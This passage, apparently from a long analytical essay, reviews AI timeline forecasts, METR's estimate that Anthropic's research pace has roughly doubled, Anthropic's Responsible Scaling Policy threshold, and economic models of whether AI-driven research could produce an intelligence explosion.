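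| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set out a scenario in which AI went from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Many readers took that as the date the group expected, and the group later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would have put that transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

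The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, and although no measurement required it, he cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, this time at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole revision.

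The authors' August forecasts had wide ranges around their medians. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029 and a range that ended in 2050.

Three months later, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland had previously expected an Automated Coder in 2030, which is an easier milestone because the 2025 definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher includes being an Automated Coder.

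### The November methods

The November update relied most on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, then estimated a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in six ways.

| Method | Date | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
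| Labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff's own estimates of their uplift |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Claude's ratings of tasks |
| Research uplift gained per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 | Pace of progress; staff's estimates for the December date |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | An assumed software intelligence explosion |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 | METR's assessment and the model's existing assumptions |

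The first method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate. It gives July or September, depending on whether the authors allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The labour-uplift method gives the latest date. Its authors think that an exponential trend is probably too cautious, but that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. These two methods and the automation-level method all leave out the possibility that automation speeds up research further, so all three dates could be too late even if the inputs are right.

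The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Each extra point seems to increase research uplift by more than the last. Extending that pattern gives December 2027 if the staff's figures are accurate, or July if all the speed-up from automation has come in the past year. Davidson's model, by contrast, predicts superintelligence within about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens. Because it assumes the feedback factor, it isn't separate evidence for automation.

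The filtered model gives the earliest date. The authors ran their existing model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In a typical run they kept, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September, and further automation made that taste improve faster. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later because the runs they kept had slower growth.

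The surviving runs were unusual, since even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Filtering treats the 1.7 as known, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Suppose evidence like METR's is six times likelier if the true figure is at least 1.7 than if it is lower. Someone who started at 4% should then move to 20%, whereas filtering moves them to 100%. Someone who thinks the old model was badly wrong can reasonably go much higher. The authors do think something in it was wrong, but they looked for the cause and could not reach strong conclusions.

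They also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to change the main result.

Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, the authors give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. AI that good by then would probably require a Superhuman AI Researcher early in 2027 and rapid gains afterwards, so the figure already includes some feedback and isn't an estimate of the automation factor alone. Multiplying it by a separate probability for feedback would count part of the same uncertainty twice.

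### How much the agreement is worth

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the filtered model was used to decide which of its settings were plausible. Both of these, and the method based on ability points, depend on the recent pace of progress, which METR estimated from data at Anthropic. The December version of the ability-points method also uses the staff estimates behind the labour-uplift method. The automation levels were measured separately, but also at Anthropic, and by Anthropic's own model.

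Several of these dates would move later together if METR overestimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic, or if Anthropic had a burst of progress in 2026 that doesn't continue. The data that agreed in August were more varied, covering time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Median dates for an Automated Coder then ranged from late 2027 to 2030.

The staff estimates offer a partial check on METR's figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the overall pace would take a labour uplift of about 10, because researchers also need chips and the easier ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. This match is limited evidence, since METR interviewed staff for its assessment and the conversion is uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that an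 uplift of about 5 would double the pace. On that conversion, an uplift of 12 should have produced much more than a doubling, so either the staff are overestimating or METR's figure is too low.

Some of these forecasts can soon be checked. The filtered model's median is February 2027, and on the S-shaped reading of Anthropic's chart, Claude will be leading 90% of the company's research by the same month. If Anthropic's next figures show that share levelling off well below 90%, the straight-line date of early 2028 would also look too early.

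## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. Several of the 2027 dates in Lifland and colleagues' November update depend on this estimate. If AI has already doubled a company's pace, the company is probably closer to automating its research, and the doubling is an early sign of how much extra AI labour speeds up research.

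### How METR made the estimate

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. Anthropic did give it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

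The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try these models or get the chance to, but learned when each one became available to most of the company's staff. METR could therefore put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Claude Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

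METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the index treats difficulty. Going from 80% to 90% on a test may be a bigger step than from 60% to 70% if the last questions are much harder, but there is no measurement of how much bigger. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

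The figure also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is only catching up. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models improved. It isn't possible to tell from the public data which explanation is right.

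Most of the METR team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The team had other evidence besides the index, so it can be more confident in its central figure than the benchmark analysis alone would justify. Some well-informed people had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who according to Mowshowitz had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who shared that expectation and had only the public benchmark analysis could reasonably estimate a speed-up of less than 2 times.

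### What the index leaves out

The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a program or a marking scheme can grade the answer. METR is uncertain how closely performance on these tasks tracks broader real-world ability. Its November tests suggest that models are further behind on research judgement, where progress may also have sped up less.

A company can raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests. If Anthropic did more of this after October 2025, the index would rise faster without a matching gain in general ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark can no longer separate a good model from a better one, which could hide progress as easily as exaggerate it.

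### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI causes it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

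The people METR interviewed disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The estimate of how much AI speeds up research depends heavily on AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI is then multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, it is multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3.

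Benchmark trends have steepened before for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023 onward, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore produce a speed-up as large as the one at Anthropic. METR had evidence for attributing most of the Anthropic speed-up to AI, but Cotra points out that the public version omits METR's reasons.

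Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can use the published ranges to argue about the index result, but they have little besides METR's judgement to go on for the 80% figure.

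For now, AI mostly helps people do AI research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, takes three steps to get from a doubled pace to a labour uplift of about 10.

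Effective compute grows when companies use more training computation and when algorithms improve. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year, and the total pace then doubled from two units to four. If computation still adds one, algorithms must add three, which means they are improving three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, they would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

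Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. She gives labour and chips about equal weight, so if the supply of chips stays on its previous path, research output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

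In her last step, Cotra argues that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips was enough to offset this. Now the ideas run out faster while the number of people grows at about its old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. For example, six months at triple speed covers a year and a half of progress at the old pace, one year more than usual. If each year's worth of old-pace progress makes the next advance take 30% more work, an uplift of 6 at the start would have to reach about 8. To account for several months of faster progress, Cotra raises her estimate from a range of 4–9 to about 10, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

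The table starts with the 9 from the second step and changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which would raise every figure in the last column.

| Assumption | Algorithmic speed-up that labour must explain | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: pace doubled, all because of AI labour; equal weights throughout | 3 | 9 |
| The pace rose only 1.4-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 |
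| The pace tripled | 5 | 25 |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Labour has twice the weight of chips | 3 | 5.2 |
| Labour has half the weight of chips | 3 | 27 |
| Researchers have twice the expected chips for experiments | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The weight given to labour matters about as much as the size of the speed-up. If chips are the tighter constraint, doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of 27, far more than Anthropic's staff report, so AI probably hasn't doubled the pace. Redwood Research guesses that an uplift of about 5 would be enough, which fits a model where labour counts for roughly twice as much as chips.

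The possibility in the last row is hard to rule out from public evidence. METR excluded faster growth in training computation, but a company can also move chips from other work to experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day outside, and thinks, reads, talks and types ten times faster. Having ten times as many staff would achieve less than this, because they would have to coordinate. In April, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was speeding up all their work, including meetings, by a factor of four.

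### How far to believe people about their own speed

The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, METR had experienced software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had sped them up.

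That result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In February, METR (2026) reported that it had repeated the experiment with newer tools and that the raw results showed some speed-up. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that developers were probably faster than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for how much. The 2025 trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers were wrong about even the direction of the effect.

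Estimates also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR had expected the speed figure to be larger. When a task becomes quick, people do more of it, including some that wasn't worth doing before. If the same ratio held for the Slack polls, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean about a 6- to 8-fold gain in value. METR had some doubts about the size of even the survey's figures.

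Some estimates count output instead of relying on people's memory. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they had in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran a similar figure through several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This holds only if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is a big assumption because AI can easily write long code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

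Nobody has measured the uplift at Anthropic directly. Based on the table, an uplift of 3 would fit a 1.4-fold rise in the pace, while an uplift near 10 would fit a doubling. A randomised trial inside the company would help to choose between them, but researchers who depend on AI might not agree to work without it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has written a doubled pace into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling severe risks from its models. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

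The other, which Cotra calls the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, is a doubling of the pace of progress. The threshold is met if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at baseline. The baseline is based on both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

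This test differs somewhat from METR's. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, when Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have been relatively slow. Anthropic's progress over the past year could fall short of a doubling if compared with its fastest earlier period. The threshold is easier to meet in other respects, because AI has to account for only a substantial part of the speed-up, and a doubling that is expected but not yet observed also counts.

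METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of Anthropic's risk reports. The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had emerged since, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

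By August that overlooked possibility was the main issue. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public version's "less than a factor of 2" sounded more reassuring than the evidence justified.

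Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing then changed quickly. In the first, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended filing on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it stated that the company had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

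A company has good reason to count the acceleration it expects, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is over, and waiting for the scores would mean acting late. But this leaves outsiders with even less to check. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them, and the filing doesn't include the models' names, a date or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects.

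## Whether faster research would keep making itself faster

The second factor, feedback, depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the shrinking supply of easy discoveries slows it down. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself.

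### A simple growth model

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, or how much research AI can do on a given stock of chips. Several recent studies start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Ord describes how it applies to AI, and it can be written like this:

growth rate of S = k × (research effort)^λ × S^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort makes S grow only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, growth slows by 29% each time S doubles. One of Tadepalli's examples of an easy gain that nobody can make twice is removing duplicated text from training data.

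Growth in this model always slows down if the number of human researchers is fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if technology grows faster the more advanced it is, with outside inputs held fixed. It cites studies of past software progress, which estimate that acceleration isn't self-sustaining without an extra feedback loop.

AI researchers could supply that loop. Once AI does all the research, the research effort is the stock of chips multiplied by S, so the equation becomes:

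growth rate of S = k × (chips)^λ × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as S rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When the ratio is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

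### Above and below the threshold

If β is 0.5, a λ of 0.6 gives returns of 1.2, and each doubling of S takes about 7% less time than the one before. A λ of 0.4 gives returns of 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% more time.

A 7% change is small, so being above the threshold does not guarantee an explosion within a few years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate used earlier, S doubles every 7.6 months and a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes 6.3 years. The table shows how long the same gain would take after full automation, with and without an immediate jump in pace.

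| | Starting at the old pace | Starting at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, accelerating | 4.7 years | 5.7 months |
| λ = 0.4, fading | 8.8 years | 10.5 months |

With the tenfold jump, more than six years of algorithmic progress fits into less than a year in both cases. By the end, research in the accelerating case runs at 20 times the old pace and is still speeding up, while in the fading case it has slowed to five times the old pace. Many people would call either case an intelligence explosion. Without the jump, neither case looks like one for years, although research in the accelerating case eventually becomes very fast.

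Over a few years, the size of the jump in research effort may matter more than whether returns are above the threshold. Speeding up research tenfold would take 46 times the effort if λ is 0.6 and 316 times if it is 0.4. GovAI suggests that the research workforce could go from thousands of humans to the equivalent of millions, which would be enough in both cases if research needed only labour.

### Estimating the returns from past progress

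Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either exponent by dividing the growth rate of a field's efficiency by the growth rate of its research effort over a period of steady growth. In Tadepalli's central estimates, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year (1.33 doublings), while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold (1.24 doublings). Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives returns of 1.07.

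Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. The last column below shows what each would mean for the growth model if β is 0.5.

| Basis of the estimate | Returns | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 27% less |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 9% less |
| Computer vision, used by Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7% less |
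| Efficiency of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2% less |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 6% more |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Much of this uncertainty comes from the efficiency figures, because estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. One source tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test with openly available models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a 3.2-fold improvement each year, with a range from 1.5 to nearly 7.

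Two studies for the research group Forethought used such estimates to ask what would happen after full automation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated the returns at between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion would be. They simulated many combinations of three uncertain quantities: how much research speeds up when AI takes over, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

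Those are close to direct estimates of the feedback factor. The simulated gains come from software alone, but they are measured in years of overall progress at recent rates, which includes the contribution from more chips. The drop from 60% to 20% also shows how much the answer depends on the size of the explosion.

### Chips for experiments

A shortage of chips for experiments would slow automated research less if extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below 1, labour and chips are complements, and the scarcer one limits research output, however much of the other is added.

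The next table shows how much research output would rise if AI labour increased but the chips for experiments didn't, with labour and chips weighted equally. The middle column uses the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used.

| Increase in AI labour | Perfect substitutes | Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | Complements (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 51-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
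| 1,000-fold | 501-fold | 32-fold | 2.0-fold |

In the last column, no amount of AI labour can more than double research output. If that column is right, full automation would give a modest, one-off speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which column is closest to the truth. They collected data on labour and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, then fitted two versions of the model, which gave opposite answers. Labour and chips looked like good substitutes in the version that counted all research computing equally, but like complements in the version that allowed for the growing size of frontier models.

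The disagreement comes from how large a model researchers need to test an idea. If a small model is enough, better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If an idea has to be tested at the size of the latest model, making that model ten times larger means the same chips can run only a tenth as many experiments. *RSI Simulator*, a web game that the investment firm Paradigm based on several of these models of AI progress, includes research suggesting that some algorithmic progress has depended on increasing scale. That would tighten the limit on experiments.

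The estimates of returns in the previous section have the same problem. Companies were adding chips as well as staff, so some of the progress that Tadepalli credits to staff may have come from chips. If research chips grew as fast as the world's total AI computing power, about 3.3-fold a year, and mattered as much as staff, then total research input grew 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. That lowers the estimated returns from 1.07 to 0.9. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't, so the effective returns are only half of 0.9, or 0.45, which is far below the threshold.

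If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, the figure goes back up to 0.9. These inputs are rough, and a higher estimate of efficiency progress could put both figures above 1. But whether experiments come to need less compute changes the figure by a factor of two, more than the gap between most of the published estimates.

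### Work that stays with people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a bottleneck that economists call Baumol's cost disease. When some sectors of an economy become much more productive, the sectors that don't improve take up a growing share of spending, and whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" limits the whole economy. The same could happen in research. If AI runs experiments a thousand times faster but people still have to decide which results to trust, research will be limited by how fast they can decide.

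In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI research agents to robots that help pick apples. The robots quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the high ones. A company that had just got such robots would progress quickly at first, then slow down once only the high fruit remained. Progress would speed up again only if the robots could reach higher.

Tadepalli's model includes both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work it does per chip. Many copies of a weak AI can't make up for a missing ability. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But capability alone isn't enough either, because automating more tasks with a fixed number of AI workers just leaves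 fewer workers for each task.

An explosion in this model requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If people still have to do 10% of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, research output can rise at most tenfold, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli treats as most likely, the ceiling is about 370-fold. Someone who expects a hard limit at 90% automation is therefore assuming that research tasks can't easily substitute for one another.

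Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is improving from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do, so two doublings would reduce the share of work done by people from 50% to about 8%. Even counting only the part of horizon growth that comes from software, Tadepalli finds capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

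That figure probably makes AI's capability look more certain than it is. The calculation assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, but horizons vary enormously with the kind of work. Judging which direction to pursue might take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of coding. METR's tasks also include little of the work between tasks that Narayanan expects people to keep doing.

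Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for six uncertain inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress did.

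Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, almost exactly on the threshold, so roughly half the simulations would fall on each side however wide the uncertainty was. The model also leaves out chips for experiments, which probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is. It counts AI with better research taste than any human only as an efficiency gain on that task, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

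The 49% also measures something different from the feedback factor. Tadepalli counts a simulation as an explosion if growth keeps accelerating in the long run, however slowly. With returns of 1.07, the acceleration could go unnoticed for decades. A large jump followed by a gradual slowdown wouldn't count, even if it compressed six years of progress into ten months.

### Training runs and the limits of efficiency

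In the growth model, every improvement immediately helps find the next one. In practice, someone has to design and train a new AI system before it can do better research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time" and argues that most models neglect it.

In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. After four years, the model has gone through infinitely many doublings. It reaches infinity only because each doubling, or generation, takes half as long as the one before. Ord proves that if the generation time has a minimum, the model can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each generation.

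An explosion within a few years could still happen under this limit. Suppose each generation takes three months, about as long as it takes to train a new leading model. If the four generations in a year improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain is 1,024-fold. Growth can be much faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and Ord considers this the default for such a feedback loop. But each generation has to bring a large gain to fit years of progress into months. A 20% improvement every three months would only double efficiency in a year.

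AI can also make some improvements without waiting for a new model to be trained from scratch, by fine-tuning an existing model or improving the software around it. If an intelligence explosion relied mostly on such changes, each round of improvement could be much faster, but the potential gains may be smaller.

Efficiency must also have some limit, which affects the size of an explosion more than its initial speed. In one projection, Forethought assumed that algorithms could become another thousand times more efficient over roughly a decade. At the recent rate, that gain would take more than six years of algorithmic progress. But the computing power used in the largest training runs has also been growing 4.5-fold a year, so the same gain equals only about 2.7 years of overall progress. If software could improve no further than that, even an instant explosion would fall short of the three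 years of progress to which Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance.

Davidson and Houlden expected more room for improvement than that. They based their estimate on asking people how AI efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain and how large the gains might be. Davidson calls these estimates especially speculative. A wider range would make both a very large explosion and one that stops early more likely.

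### The case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than any of these central estimates. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, that puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, below the bottom of Tadepalli's range. Naam still expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies, and says he could be wrong.

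The most striking evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) comes from OpenAI. The company's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write), but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of AI use.

These figures show that counting tokens exaggerates how much AI helps, but they provide little evidence about the returns to research effort. A researcher who runs 1.6 times as many experiments may also choose better ones. Chips may have limited the number of experiments, in which case the figures are evidence of that bottleneck and not of a lack of useful work from AI. People may also waste tokens when tokens are cheap.

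A measurement of today's loop can also be low because people still do most of the work. Suppose a 1% rise in AI's efficiency raises total research effort by a sixth of 1%. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the loop's strength is then 0.2, a fifth of the threshold of 1. With full automation, the same λ and β give 1.2. Naam replies that diminishing returns persist when AI does all the research. They do, but β already accounts for them, and the loop still crosses the threshold in this example. To rule out an explosion, Naam would need evidence that the loop stays weak as the human share of the work shrinks.

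*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Naam also cited the lack of any visible acceleration. Several weeks later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, which weakens that part of his case.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in November, after METR's estimate. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

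Rising costs are good evidence that β is above zero, and evidence against the view that research will become self-sustaining just because AI does it. But ideas also get harder to find in Tadepalli's and Forethought's models, and both allow an explosion. Returns fall below 1 only if costs rise so fast that doubling research effort less than doubles efficiency. Total spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because much of it goes to larger training runs. A company could spend more on each advance mainly because it is building bigger models, even if improving its algorithms costs no more than before.

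### Whether a million agents would help

In his second post, Naam argues that running huge numbers of AI agents in parallel mostly adds speed, because a company can work on many problems at once, but does much less to solve problems that were too hard for one agent. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks forecasts of an explosion assume far larger gains from extra agents than those experiments show.

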